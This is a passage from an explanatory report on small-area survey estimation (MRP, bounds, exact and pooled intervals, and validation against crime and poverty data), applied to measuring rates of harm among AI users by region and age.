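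The use model is also unnecessary when the target is a single cell. The rate among young users in the region is h, or 6%, whatever the value of u. In the earlier survey with 96 cells, the analyst could map the rate among users in each cell without a use model, but would need one to combine the cells into 12 regional rates.

Random error in u is usually a minor problem. Li and Si (2022), in *Embedded multilevel regression and poststratification*, divide the variance of an estimate into the part that would remain if the cell counts were known and the part that comes from estimating them. Suppose each harm rate in the example has a standard error of 1 point, each use rate has a standard error of 5 points, and all four errors are independent. The rate among users would have a standard error of 0.81 points if the use rates were known exactly, and 0.83 points with the error in u included. In practice,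 analysts draw many plausible values of u and h from the two fitted models and calculate the rate for each draw, so the spread of the results reflects both sources of error.

Bias in u is more worrying, and a larger sample does not remove it. Suppose AI users are twice as likely as non-users of the same age to answer the survey, as is plausible in an online survey. Estimated use would then be 82% among the young and 33% among the old. The estimated rate would be 4.8% instead of 5.1% among users, and 2.8% instead of 2.3% among residents. Weighting by age would not help, because the bias is within each age group. Li and Si warn that their estimates are also biased if taking part depends on the variable missing from the census.

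The same kind of bias in h would distort the estimate more. If harmed users were one and a half times as likely to respond as other users, the estimated rate among users would be about 7.5%. Metrick and Wang show that such bias can be large. Their uncorrected MRP estimates for 2020 put the Republican vote share 16 points too low on average, even after adjusting for age, gender, race and education. They explain that a model fitted to respondents describes people like the respondents, who may differ from the voters.

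The data for the use model can also come from a second, larger survey that asks about AI use but not about harm. *Small Area Estimation of General Indicators in Off-Census Years* tests this idea for poverty. In its simulations, census data that were 20% out of date produced substantial bias, while a current survey ten times the size of the main one produced almost none. The paper also finds that the usual error estimates can be too low unless they include the second survey's sampling error. The two surveys would need to define AI use in the same way and, because use is changing quickly, cover the same period.

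### Bounds from separate census tables

Even for ordinary demographic variables, the full poststratification table is often unavailable. To protect privacy, a statistical office may publish one table of age by sex for each district and another of education, without saying how many young women have degrees. These separate totals are called margins, and many different full tables can match them.

Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, proposes calculating the range of estimates that the margins allow. The cells' shares of the population are unknown, but they must add up to the published margins, and none can be negative. The MRP estimate is a weighted sum of these shares, so its lowest and highest possible values can be found by solving two linear programs, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can handle. The values from the lowest to the highest are exactly those consistent with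 the margins.

Marbach tested the method on four Swiss referendums, which covered naturalisation decisions, government communication during campaigns, a VAT increase and a ban on new minarets. The census had a joint table of age, gender and education for each of the 26 cantons, but no data on party identification, a strong predictor of votes. Marbach used each party's share of the canton's vote in the federal election as the missing margin. For comparison, a classic MRP estimate used only the census table for poststratification.

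The bounds were 1.6 percentage points apart on average. In three of the four referendums, even the least accurate estimates within the bounds had a smaller mean squared error than the classic estimates. Knowing the parties' overall shares therefore helped, even though nobody knew how party support varied with age, gender and education within each canton.

Bounds are not always this narrow. Their width depends on three things:

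- **The margins.** If nearly everyone in a district belongs to one category, there are few ways to arrange the rest.
- **How strongly the variables predict the outcome.** If party made no difference to how people voted, it wouldn't matter which cells the party's supporters were in.
- **The structure of the model.** Marbach's main model assumed that party had the same effect (in log-odds) at every age and level of education. When it allowed the effect of party to vary with age, gender and education, the average width rose from 1.6 to 4.6 points.

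A second test used US referendums on same-sex marriage in 174 state senate districts, with age as the missing variable. The extra margin helped little. The classic estimates had a mean squared error of 0.013, near the middle of the 0.011 to 0.016 range that the bounds allowed. Earlier researchers had reported a clear gain from adding age, but Marbach traced it to a coding error that gave each age group the effect for the next-younger group. Such mistakes are easy to make when the categories in the model and the table do not match.

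### When AI use is the missing variable

In the earlier example of a region with 1,000 young and 1,000 old residents, an analyst might know that 900 residents use AI, but not how many of them are young. The rate among users could then be anywhere from 2%, if all 900 are old, to 6%, if all are young. Knowing the total number of users therefore does not narrow the range that the harm model already gave.

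These bounds are wide because the effect of use on harm differs greatly by age. Using AI raises a young person's risk of harm from their own use from zero to 6%, but an old person's only to 2%. Strong interactions of this kind also widened the Swiss bounds. The Swiss width of 1.6 points is small for a referendum in which about half the voters say yes, but it would be large for a harm rate of 5%.

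The choice of denominator matters even more for a product with few users. If only 40 of the 2,000 residents use product X and the harm rates are the same, the bounds for the rate among residents are 0.04% and 0.12%, which may be narrow enough for a health department. The bounds among the product's users are still 2% and 6%, so a regulator interested in product X has to find out who its users are.

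Partial information can narrow the bounds considerably. With Marbach's method, the analyst can add any fact that can be written as a linear restriction on the cell shares. If other surveys suggest that between 10% and 30% of old people in the region use AI, then 100 to 300 of the 900 users are old, and the rate among users is between 4.7% and 5.6%. That range may be precise enough for many purposes, but only if the 10% and 30% figures are trustworthy.

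### Three ways to fill in the table

Bounds give a range, but most clients want a single figure. Marbach compares three ways to construct the missing table, each of which needs a further assumption.

The simplest is a **synthetic table**, which treats the variables as independent and multiplies the margins. Metrick and Wang built their 120 cells per congressional district this way. The error may be tolerable for demographic variables, but it is serious for AI use, because independence implies that young and old people are equally likely to be users. In the example, each group would have 450 users, which again gives the wrong rate of 4%.

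Raking starts from a survey's own cross-tabulation and repeatedly rescales its rows and columns until they match the known margins. It keeps the survey's odds ratio, which here compares the odds of using AI among the young with the odds among the old. In the survey in which users were twice as likely to respond, the bias changes the estimated level of use but not the odds ratio, so raking to the correct total of 900 users recovers the true table. If only old users were over-represented, the odds ratio would be wrong, and raking would give a rate of 4.8%.

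**Model-based imputation** predicts the missing variable from the census variables, as the use model above does. According to *MRP with Noncensus Variables*, another chapter of the online tutorial, Kastellec and colleagues proposed extending the table in this way in 2015. The analyst can also adjust the model's predictions to match a known total. In the two-cell example, shifting the log-odds of use by the same amount in both cells gives exactly the same answer as raking.

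The table below compares the methods when users are twice as likely as non-users to respond. The true numbers are 700 young and 200 old users.

| Method | Young users | Old users | Rate among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | 450 | 450 | 4.0% |
| Use model, total unknown | 824 | 333 | 4.8% |
| Raking, or use model adjusted to the total | 700 | 200 | 5.1% |
| Bounds from the total alone | 0 to 900 | 900 to 0 | 2.0% to 6.0% |

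When there are many cells, a model of AI use has an advantage over the survey's cross-tabulation because, as Li and Si note, it can predict use in cells where the survey has no respondents. But the predictions depend on the form of the model. In one of Li and Si's simulations, the model for the missing variable left out interactions that existed in the population, and its cell counts were much more biased than those from two methods that relied on the observed frequencies.

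Even so, modelling the missing variable was far better than ignoring it when it helped define the subgroups. Ignoring it produced biases of at least 3.3 percentage points in those subgroups, compared with at most 1.1 points for the three methods that estimated the counts. When census variables alone defined the subgroups, including the missing variable made little difference.

Li and Si also applied the methods to a survey of 2,228 New Yorkers about food insecurity. The census did not record who had visited a food agency in the past year, just as it does not record who uses AI. Including this variable made little difference to the estimates for whole income groups. But among people with incomes below $35,000, about 25% of visitors were food insecure, compared with 11% of non-visitors. An analyst who wants a rate for visitors therefore has to include agency visits in the estimation, and the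 same applies to AI use when estimating a rate for AI users.

Raking and imputation both assume that the variables are related in the same way locally as nationally. Marbach explains that researchers tend to apply the national pattern everywhere because local samples are usually too small to show the pattern in each place. Suppose a large employer in one region has given its staff a chatbot, and 50% of old people there use AI instead of the usual 20%. The true rate among users there is 4.3%, but the national pattern gives 5.1%. Raking to the region's correct total of 1,200 users lowers the estimate only to 4.8%, because it still uses the national odds ratio, which is wrong for this region.

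A model of AI use that includes a region-by-age effect could correct much of this error. The survey of 5,000 adults has about 104 respondents in each combination of region and age band, which is enough to distinguish 50% use from 20%. But the survey may have only a handful of old respondents in a county, so the model would pull the county's estimate of use back towards the national pattern.

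## What the uncertainty intervals do and do not cover

Direct and pooled estimates can both differ from the true value, so analysts normally publish an interval with each one. A method's interval coverage is how often its intervals actually contain the true value, which is meant to be 95% of the time for 95% intervals. For rare harms in small groups, coverage can be well below 95%. It can also average 95% across all groups while being close to zero for the groups that suffer the most harm.

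### Direct intervals for rare harms

The textbook (Wald) interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 3 cases among 26 users, the estimate is 11.5% and the interval runs from −0.7% to 23.8%, although a rate cannot be negative. With no cases among 26 users, the interval has zero width. About 35% of samples of this size have no cases when the true rate is 4%, so the Wald interval contains that rate only about 65% of the time.

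The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, instead uses the binomial probability of each possible number of cases. Its upper limit is the rate at which a sample would have the observed number of cases or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For no cases among 26, the analyst solves (1 − p)²⁶ = 0.025 and gets 13%. A cell with no reported harm could therefore have a rate more than three times the national 4%. For 3 cases among 26, the interval runs from 2.4% to 30.2%. Exact intervals are conservative, and when the true rate is 4%, they contain it about 98% of the time.

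This calculation still assumes a simple random sample. Korn and Graubard proposed an adjustment for other designs in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, and Ward (2019) notes that many national health surveys need it. The analyst multiplies the effective sample size by the weighted estimate to get an effective number of cases, then enters both numbers into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which also works with fractions of a case. A further correction applies when the survey has few clusters.

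The adjustment makes a large difference at realistic design effects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of attitudes to AI among 1,320 US adults, an average of about 26 per state, with a design effect of 1.67. At that design effect, 26 respondents are about as informative as a simple random sample of 16. The interval for 3 cases widens to roughly 1% to 38%, and the upper limit for no cases rises from 13% to 21%. The 21% uses the whole survey's design effect, because a cell with no cases has no variance from which to calculate its own.

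### When agencies withhold an estimate

Statistical agencies have rules for deciding when a direct estimate is too unreliable to publish. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out the rules of the main US health statistics agency, which rely on the Korn-Graubard interval. The agency normally withholds a proportion if any of these is true:

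- The sample or the effective sample is smaller than 30.
- The interval is at least 30 percentage points wide.
- The interval is between 5 and 30 points wide, and its width is more than 130% of the estimate.

The rules allow an estimate to be published if its interval is no wider than 5 points and the sample is large enough and contains at least one case. If there are no cases, a statistician reviews the estimate using the actual sample size, because the effective sample size is undefined. The rules also call for a review when the survey has too few clusters to estimate the variance well.

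All 96 cells in the running example fail the first rule. Most of the 12 regions would fail too. A region with 8 cases among 208 users has an estimate of 3.8% and an interval from 1.7% to 7.4%, so the width is about 150% of the estimate. At a rate of 4%, a subgroup would need an effective sample of about 270 users to pass.

Parker and colleagues give a real example involving high blood pressure in children. The survey included 447 non-Hispanic Black children, but the effective sample size was only 145. The estimate was 2.0%, with an interval from 0.3% to 6.4%, which is too wide to publish. Canada's statistical agency instead uses the coefficient of variation and withholds estimates for which it exceeds 33.3%. By that standard, Wakefield and colleagues could not have published direct estimates of child wasting for 69 of Zambia's 115 districts. Imprecise direct estimates like these are a common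 reason for using a model.

### Intervals from a pooled model

A Bayesian model gives a probability distribution, called the posterior distribution, for each cell's true rate. The central 95% of this distribution is the 95% posterior interval. In the example, the cell with 3 cases has a pooled estimate of 5.6% and a standard error of 1.8 points, so its interval runs from about 2% to 9% and is a quarter as wide as the exact direct interval.

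Analysts who use empirical Bayes usually report a mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. As Fuglstad and colleagues explain, the posterior variance plays the same role in a fully Bayesian analysis. In 1990, Prasad and Rao published a widely used formula for estimating the mean squared error under models such as Fay-Herriot:

estimated mean squared error = g₁ + g₂ + 2g₃

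The first term, g₁ = A × D ÷ (A + D), is the error that would remain if the analyst knew the regression and A, the variance of the true differences between cells. The second term, g₂, is the error from estimating the regression, and g₃ is the error from estimating A. The formula counts g₃ twice because using an estimate of A makes g₁ too small on average, by roughly g₃.

In the example, g₁ is 3.15, g₂ is 0.12 and g₃ is 0.24, so g₁ + g₂ + 2g₃ is 3.75. The standard error rises from 1.77 to 1.94 points, and the interval widens slightly to 1.8%–9.4%.

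*Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) describes simulations with only 30 areas and no predictors. Uncorrected empirical Bayes intervals contained the true value far too rarely when estimates depended mostly on the model's prediction, as they do in the example, where the prediction has 79% of the weight. The corrected intervals seemed too wide.

### Right on average, wrong for the worst-hit group

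Even a correct pooled interval has a weaker coverage guarantee than a direct one. *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (Burris and Hoff, 2018) shows that a pooled interval's coverage is 95% on average over subgroups whose true rates follow the model. For a particular subgroup, coverage depends on how far the true rate is from the model's prediction. It is above 95% when the two are close and can fall to almost zero when they are far apart.

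Suppose the true rate in one cell of the example is 12%, three times the average. Its direct estimate will average about 12%, but pooling lowers that average to 5.7%. The interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate, so it includes 12% only if at least 7 of the 26 respondents report a harm, which happens about 3% of the time.

| True rate in the cell | Pooled 95% interval contains it | Exact direct interval contains it |
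|---|---|---|
| 4% | over 99% of the time | 98% |
| 6% | over 99% | 98% |
| 8% | 63% | 99% |
| 10% | 11% | 99% |
| 12% | 3% | 99% |

Burris and Hoff derive a formula for this when sampling errors are normal. In the notation used here, it is:

interval coverage = Φ(k + 1.96√(1 + D/A)) − Φ(k − 1.96√(1 + D/A)), where k = √D × (true rate − prediction) ÷ A

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. In the example, the formula gives 50% when the true rate is 4.4 points from the prediction. When the true rate is 12%, the formula gives almost zero instead of the correct 3%, because real counts of a rare harm vary more at a higher rate and are skewed towards high values.

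Checking only the average coverage can miss this failure completely. In the earlier case of a targeted community, the true rate was 3.6% in 92 cells and 13.6% in the other four. The pooled intervals would contain the true rate nearly every time in the 92 ordinary cells but less than 1% of the time in the four targeted ones. Average coverage would still be about 96%.

The main objection to using small-area estimation to find concentrated harm is that the interval for a high-harm cell can miss its true rate. A cell with a true rate of 12% would typically produce an estimate of about 5.7%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 9%. An official who read that result would reasonably conclude that a rate of 12% was very unlikely.

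### Protecting unusual groups

Better predictors help if they identify the unusual cells. Suppose a regression that uses police reports predicts 11% for the cell with a true rate of 12%, and true rates typically differ from the predictions by 1 point. The interval would run from about 9% to 13% and almost always contain the true rate. But if the same regression did not capture the cause of the high rate and predicted 4%, the interval could never reach 12%, even if all 26 respondents reported a harm. Good predictors narrow every interval, including those for cells where the prediction is badly wrong.

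Another option is a prior distribution with heavier tails, which allows for a few extreme cells. In the targeted-community example, an analyst who knew both rates would give a cell with 3 cases a 16% chance of being targeted, so an interval containing at least 95% of the probability would have to include 13.6%. Targeted cells have 3 or more cases about 71% of the time, so coverage for them would rise from less than 1% to 71%. But a regulator could not tell from an interval of 3.6% to 13.6% which kind of cell it was. Real analysts also have to estimate how heavy the tails should be. *Adaptively Robust Small Area Estimation* (2021) develops robust empirical Bayes intervals and proves that they are valid as the number of areas grows, but a survey may have only a few dozen areas.

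Burris and Hoff propose intervals with 95% coverage for every area. They extend a method from *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu and Hoff, 2016). An ordinary direct interval contains every candidate rate except those for which the direct estimate would be among the highest 2.5% or the lowest 2.5% of possible results. The new method also uses 5% in total but divides it unequally between high and low results. For candidate rates well above the area's predicted rate, it assigns nearly all of the 5% to low results, so it rules out those rates more readily.

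The interval contains the true rate 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. A bad prediction widens the interval but does not reduce its coverage, as long as the prediction uses only other areas' data. With normal errors and D fixed at 14.8, the interval for 3 cases among 26 would run from about 4% to 18%, compared with 4% to 19% for the direct interval and 2% to 9% for the pooled one.

In simulations with 49 areas, the new intervals were on average between 0.4% and 13.2% narrower than direct intervals. Burris and Hoff also estimated radon levels for 196 counties in four Midwestern states, where many counties had fewer than ten measured homes. The intervals were 23% to 26% narrower on average, partly because the method also pooled information about the variances. They were still usually wider than empirical Bayes intervals.

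The guarantee depends on normally distributed sampling errors, which 26 yes-or-no answers about a rare harm do not have. Burris and Hoff left discrete outcomes to future work. As a simple precaution, a survey of AI harm could publish the exact direct interval next to the pooled one, so that readers see that 3 cases among 26 are compatible with a rate of 12%, or even 30%.

### Maps and rankings

Pooling is less harmful when a health department only needs to know where to investigate first. If every cell has 26 users and the model has no predictors, pooling leaves the cells in the same order, so the cell with the most cases still comes first even if its interval is far too low.

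When sample sizes differ, pooling changes how areas rank. Gelman and Price show this with simulated cancer rates for US counties, in which the true rates were unrelated to population. The average county had 80,000 people, but the expected average population was 16,000 among the tenth of counties with the highest raw rates and 190,000 among the tenth with the highest pooled rates. As a result, neither the map of raw rates nor the map of pooled rates showed where the true rates were highest.

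The same would happen with AI harm. In the example, 10% of all cells have a true rate above 6.6%. The pooled estimate would exceed 6.6% in about 7% of cells with 260 users, but in only about 1% of cells with 26 users. Gelman and Price add that spatial models can reduce such distortions but not remove them. They also note that maps of statistical significance have a similar fault, because even a tiny difference is significant in a large enough sample.

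Gelman and Price suggest drawing several maps, each showing one set of true rates that is plausible under the model. A county with no data would appear in the top tenth on about one map in ten, and a well-sampled county with a very high rate would appear there on nearly all of them. If the model is right, sample size does not affect a county's chance of being in the top tenth on any one map. But Gelman and Price expect most audiences to find several maps confusing, and they know of no satisfactory map for general use.

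A table can summarise many such draws by giving each cell's probability of being in the top tenth. In the example, that probability is about 3% for a cell with no cases among 26, 30% for one with 3 cases, and over 99% for one with 30 cases among 260. Wakefield and colleagues did this for the worst fifth of Zambia's districts. In their unadjusted model, Mafinga had the highest estimated rate of wasting but was not the district most likely to be in the worst fifth, because its estimate was less certain.

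These probabilities depend on the same model as the intervals. If an agency investigated only cells with a probability above 50%, a cell with 26 users would need at least 5 cases to qualify. Such a cell with a true rate of 12% would qualify only about 19% of the time. Lowering the cut-off to 25% would raise that figure to 62%, but about 8% of cells with a true rate of 4% would also qualify. The right cut-off depends on whether missing a hot spot is worse than wasting an investigation.

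### When the variance estimate fails

All pooled intervals need a reasonable sampling variance, which direct estimates often lack. Wakefield and colleagues' remedy is to add made-up "phantom" clusters, which they tested by simulating 1,000 surveys of a population with about the same rate of wasting as Zambia. They built 80% intervals around the direct estimates, before any pooling, and compared adding phantom clusters nowhere, everywhere, and only where the variance formula failed.

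All three strategies produced interval coverage below 80%. Making no changes was worst, partly because zero-width intervals almost always miss the true value. Adding phantom clusters only where necessary brought coverage closest to 80%, while adding them everywhere gave the best results on a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses according to their size. With much larger samples and a rate of about 50%, coverage was close to the intended level under every strategy, so the low coverage is due to sparse data.

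The choice also affected the real estimates. Without the remedy, the model treated districts with no usable variance as if they had no data. Most of these districts had no cases of wasting, so this discarded evidence that their rates were low. The district estimates combined to a national rate of 4.7% without the remedy and 4.4% with it, compared with a direct estimate of 4.2%. A survey of AI harm could make the same comparison, since its direct national estimate should be reliable even when its cell estimates are not.

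The remedy may also make some intervals too narrow. In Lavushimanda district, the interval shrank from 2%–11% to 5%–10%. An exact interval for the district's 5 cases among 55 children runs from 3% to 20%, even without allowing for clustering. The model also uses data from the rest of the province, but there was little information about how much rates vary within the district.

### Why survey weights must enter the model

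An interval can also be centered on the wrong value because the model ignores how the survey chose its respondents. Suppose 20% of AI users live in cities, where 8% of users suffer the harm, compared with 3% elsewhere. The true national rate is then 4%. If half of a survey's 2,500 users come from cities, the unweighted rate will be about 5.5%, with an interval from 4.6% to 6.4%. A larger sample drawn the same way would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 5.5%.

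Area-level models avoid this by using weighted direct estimates, but in a unit-level model the analyst has to include the survey design explicitly. Fuglstad and colleagues say this usually means adding an effect for each stratum, such as urban or rural areas, and a random effect for each cluster. Gao warns that leaving out stratification and oversampling can bias the estimates and give the intervals the wrong coverage.

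Ignoring the design can also make chance differences between cells look real. Suppose the design effect in every cell is 1.67, so that D is 24.7 instead of 14.8. The direct estimates would then have a variance of about 28.7, with 24.7 from sampling and 4 from real differences. An analyst who assumed a simple random sample would subtract only 14.8 and estimate A as 13.9, more than three times its true value. The pooled estimate for the cell with 3 cases would be 7.7%, when the correct calculation gives 5.1%, and the map would again show many false hot spots.

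Fuglstad and colleagues found that standard geostatistical models, which treat risk as a continuous surface across the map, understated the uncertainty in vaccination rates for Nigerian states. These models typically leave out parts of the survey design. A narrow interval is therefore evidence of a good model only if the analyst has accounted for the design.

### Errors that no interval here includes

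All of these intervals cover sampling error, and the pooled ones also include some uncertainty about the model. None accounts for people who refuse to take part, people missing from the sampling frame, or respondents who forget a harm, conceal it or wrongly blame it on AI. Parker and colleagues state that their publication rules do not address nonresponse or measurement error.

Suppose the true rate is 4%, but harmed users are slightly more willing to answer, so the survey would find 5% no matter how many people it interviewed. With 208 users, a 95% interval would still contain the true rate about 90% of the time because it is so wide. With 2,500 users, the interval would contain it only 37% of the time, and with 25,000, almost never.

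Pooling does not remove such errors either. If the bias is the same in every cell, it raises the direct estimates, the model's predictions and the intervals alike. If it varies between cells, the model treats the variation as real differences in harm. For example, a scam could appear unusually common in a region only because victims there are more willing to talk about it.

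## How small-area estimates perform where the truth can be checked

The intervals in the previous section depend on the models behind them, so researchers test small-area methods where they know the right answer. They usually treat a census or a very large survey as the whole population, draw small samples from it and compare the estimates with the true figures. This tests the model well, but a sample drawn from a complete file contains no refusals. Elections are a harder test because the estimates come from real respondents and officials count every vote. Metrick and Wang's 16-point error for 2020 shows how much worse the results can be when the people who answer differ from those who don't.

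### Poverty maps and census data

Few censuses record income, but some in Mexico and Brazil do. In *Evaluating Alternative Approaches to Small Area Estimation of Poverty*, Dang, Do and colleagues (2025) used five census extracts from the two countries to compare seven ways of estimating poverty in municipalities. They simulated household surveys from the census files and checked each method's estimates against poverty rates based on the census's labour income data. The paper is a conference draft, so its figures may change.

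The best methods ranked the municipalities very accurately. Estimates from a unit-level model with household, neighbourhood and municipal predictors had an average rank correlation with the truth of 0.956 in Mexico and 0.969 in Brazil (1 is a perfect ranking). Leaving out the household predictors lowered these figures only to 0.954 and 0.965. Fay-Herriot models were nearly as good under favourable conditions but fell behind when samples were small or biased, especially if the researchers did not smooth the variance estimates. A high rank correlation does not guarantee that the estimated rates are at the right level, because a map with every rate at half its true value would still rank the places perfectly.

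Where there is no recent census, analysts can use satellite and other map data as predictors. Merfeld and colleagues report that this improves precision as much as making the sample three to seven times larger, which reduces standard errors by about 42% to 62%. This gain is relative to the precision of direct estimates, and does not measure the estimates' error against a census. They warn that estimates based on map data can differ considerably from census-based ones in particular areas, especially areas absent from the survey sample. They also say that changes in poverty are harder to estimate than levels.

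An area with no respondents has no local answers to correct a bad prediction, and the sampled areas may be a poor guide to it. Newhouse reports in *Small Area Estimation of Poverty and Wealth using Geospatial Data* that estimates are significantly more accurate for sampled areas. He attributes the difference to informative sampling, in which an area's chance of selection is related to the outcome. For example, surveys are often more likely to select populous places. If those places are also richer, a model fitted to them may underestimate poverty elsewhere.

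Health maps are harder to check against a census because a census does not record children's weight and height. In their work on wasting in Zambia, Wakefield and colleagues used simulated surveys instead.

### State opinion on 89 questions

Early tests of multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) suggested that a national survey of about 1,400 people could produce respectable estimates of opinion in every US state. But of the two main studies, one covered only two questions and the other only six. Buttice and Highton (2013) tested 89 questions in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*

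Each question came from a survey that asked it of at least 25,000 people, whom the researchers treated as the population. For each question, they drew 200 samples, each with 1,500 respondents, or about 30 per state on average. Their model used age, education, gender and race, along with each state's presidential vote and its share of religious conservatives.

The average correlation between the estimates and true state opinion ranged from 0.09 for the worst question to 0.91 for the best, with a median of 0.56. MRP did much better on 13 questions about abortion, gay rights and stem cell research than on the rest:

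| | 13 cultural questions | 76 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true state opinion | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Average error, in standard deviations of true state opinion | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Share of the differences between states explained by the state predictors | 63% | 31% |
| Share of all variation in opinion that is between states | 2.4% | 0.9% |

An average error of 0.75 standard deviations is poor, because giving every state the same average figure produces an error of 0.80 if true state opinion follows a normal distribution. MRP's error was above 0.75 for nearly half the questions, so for those it was little better than using the same figure everywhere. For more than a tenth of the questions, it was probably worse. Even so, Buttice and Highton found that direct state estimates from samples of this size typically had larger errors than MRP.

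The last two rows of the table largely explain the difference in performance. MRP worked well when the state predictors were strong and when opinion really differed between states. How well age, education, gender and race predicted individuals' answers made little difference. The researchers confirmed the pattern with simulated populations, using values near the extremes they had seen in the real questions:

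| State differences explained by predictors | Variation that is between states | Correlation with the truth | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.17 | 85% |
| 5% | 4% | 0.61 | 80% |
| 82% | 0.2% | 0.66 | 91% |
| 82% | 4% | 0.87 | 79% |

Average interval coverage was lowest in the last row, where the estimates were best. Coverage also varied widely between states, and in that row only 28% of states had coverage between 85% and 95%. The researchers built these intervals by resampling the respondents, so a fully Bayesian analysis might give different results.

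The running example of AI harm resembles the less successful questions. It has 26 users per cell, and about 1% of the variation in harm is between cells (a variance of 4 out of a total of 384). If the local predictors of AI harm were as good as those for the 76 other questions, the average error might be similar, at 0.75 standard deviations, or 1.5 percentage points on a rate of 4%.

Doubling the sample from 1,500 to 3,000 respondents barely improved the estimates. Increasing it to 10,000 raised the average correlation across all 89 questions from 0.58 to 0.75, and the worst estimates typically improved the most.

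An analyst with a single survey cannot tell which of these situations applies. Buttice and Highton found that a sample of 1,500 does not reliably show how strong the state predictors are or how much the states truly differ. They conclude that researchers should explain in advance why they expect their local predictors to be closely related to the outcome. For AI harm, that explanation would have to rest on evidence about what causes the harm, because there are no earlier local maps.

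### Crime victimisation

The US National Crime Victimization Survey is the closest established case of measuring harm by survey. Interviewers ask people aged 12 and over about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. For a long time, the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, published no results for areas smaller than four broad regions, because nearly every state had too few respondents for reliable yearly figures.

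Fay and Diallo (2015), in *Developmental Estimates of Subnational Crime Rates*, estimated crime rates for all 50 states, the 65 largest counties and 51 metropolitan areas. Their model combined the survey's direct estimates with crimes recorded by the police, which the FBI collects nationwide. It also used earlier years of the survey, because places with high crime tend to stay that way. A state's estimate for 2011–2013 uses its data back to 1999, with less weight on the older years.

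The researchers checked the results against direct estimates averaged over 15 years in the 36 states with at least 2 million people. For violent crime, the two estimates were within one standard error of each other in 31 of those states. But both came from the same survey, so some agreement was inevitable, and the comparison cannot detect errors caused by things like victims' reluctance to talk.

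The next table shows how much the model reduced the standard error for violent crime, compared with the 15-year direct averages. The last column gives the increase in sample size that would have had the same effect.

| State population | Number of states | Reduction in standard error | Equivalent sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 15 million | 4 | Almost none | About the same |
| 8.5 to 15 million | 7 | 10–30% | 1.2 to 2 times larger |
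| 5 to 8.5 million | 11 | 20–40% | 1.6 to 2.8 times larger |
| 2 to 5 million | 14 | 30–50% | 2 to 4 times larger |

These reductions depend on the model being right, because the researchers calculated the errors from the model. For property crime, which is more common, the reductions were generally below 25%. The gains are larger for the three-year figures that users want, because a direct estimate from three years of data has about twice the standard error of one from 15 years.

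The model helped least in the states with the smallest populations, where it was most needed. Fay and Diallo call the violent crime estimates for states with 1 to 2 million people "marginal, at best", and say that those for smaller states offer little information. Some of these states had no respondents for part or all of the period. In Montana, Wyoming and neighbouring states, the model's estimates of violent crime were closer to the national average than police figures were. The researchers thought the model had probably pulled the estimates towards the average for lack of data, although the police could instead have been missing many crimes there.

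The modelled estimates also show signs of regional bias. In eight of nine south-eastern states, the modelled rate of violent crime was higher than the 15-year direct average. In South Carolina it was 29.5 crimes per 1,000 people, compared with a direct estimate of 18.5. Police figures for the Southeast are relatively high, so they may have pushed the estimates up. No single difference proves much, but a model that treats states as exchangeable would miss an error shared by neighbouring states.

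County estimates were less precise, even though every county in the study had over 800,000 people. The estimate for Hartford County, Connecticut, was 15.9 violent crimes per 1,000 people with a standard error of 7.4, so its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 30. Only 18 of the 65 counties had a coefficient of variation of 0.25 or less, the upper end of the usual limits for publication.

### Which police records helped

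*Constructing and Disseminating Small Area Estimates from the National Crime Victimization Survey* (Fay, 2021) reports that police figures for robbery, burglary, theft and car theft each predicted their counterpart in the survey. But police figures for rape predicted assaults in the survey better than police figures for aggravated assault did, and murder had no strong relationship with violent crime in the survey.

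Home ownership is another variable that predicts harm to individuals but not differences between places. Renting households reported more violent crime than owners, but areas with more renters did not have higher rates.

Fay also found that national crime rates had large sampling errors mainly because the survey sampled whole counties or groups of counties and because a small group of victims reported many incidents. The newer estimates therefore include the share of people victimised at least once, which is a harm rate, as well as the number of crimes.

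### A larger sample and a newer model

As well as using modelling, the Bureau of Justice Statistics expanded and redesigned the survey in 2016 so that it could publish direct three-year estimates for the 22 largest states. Fay and Diallo had expected direct estimates from larger samples to be more accurate than their modelled ones.

Moore, Zimmer and colleagues (2023), in *National Crime Victimization Survey*, checked direct state estimates against police figures, using only the crimes that victims said they had reported to the police. They found no general problem that would cast doubt on the state estimates. This check is more independent than a comparison within the survey, but it cannot test the estimates of unreported crime, which are the main reason for having the survey.

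Estimates for the smaller states still require a model. Berg (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation of State-Level Crime Victimization Rates*, fitted a Fay-Herriot model to the logarithms of the crime rates, covering several types of crime and two three-year periods at once. The coefficients of variation were mostly between 10% and 30%, and usually lower than those of the direct estimates. The model passed the standard checks of fit, but these only show whether it could plausibly have produced the data. Ten years after the first modelled estimates, the results are still not official statistics.

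Berg describes the police figures as "weak covariates". Their relationship with the survey's rates of violent crime was statistically significant in 2017–2019 but not in 2020–2022. For simple assault, the most common violent crime, it was not significant in either period.

Rare crimes caused further trouble:

- **Rape and sexual assault.** The survey recorded too few cases for Fay and Diallo to model this category, so they combined it with aggravated assault. Berg's broader category also includes robbery.
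- **Car theft.** Several states had direct estimates close to zero, so Berg merged car theft with other household theft.
- **Serious violence in North Dakota.** The direct estimate for violent crime other than simple assault was zero in 2020–2022, and the modelled estimate was also almost zero. Berg considers it unreliable.

Some of Berg's standard errors also look too small. The estimated rate of burglary and trespassing in Maine in 2017–2019 was 7.6 per 1,000 households, with a standard error of 0.2. Relative to the rate, that is about as precise as the national estimate (19.7, with a standard error of 0.5), even though the national estimate uses the whole sample. A likely reason is that the model treats each state's estimated sampling variance as exact, when that estimate can be far too low, as in the Zambian districts.

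Berg suggests averaging over six years instead of three to reduce the number of zeros and stabilise the relationship with police records. This would work for crime rates that change slowly, but a six-year average could hide most of what a policymaker wants to know about a new technology.

### Where AI harm meets the conditions for success

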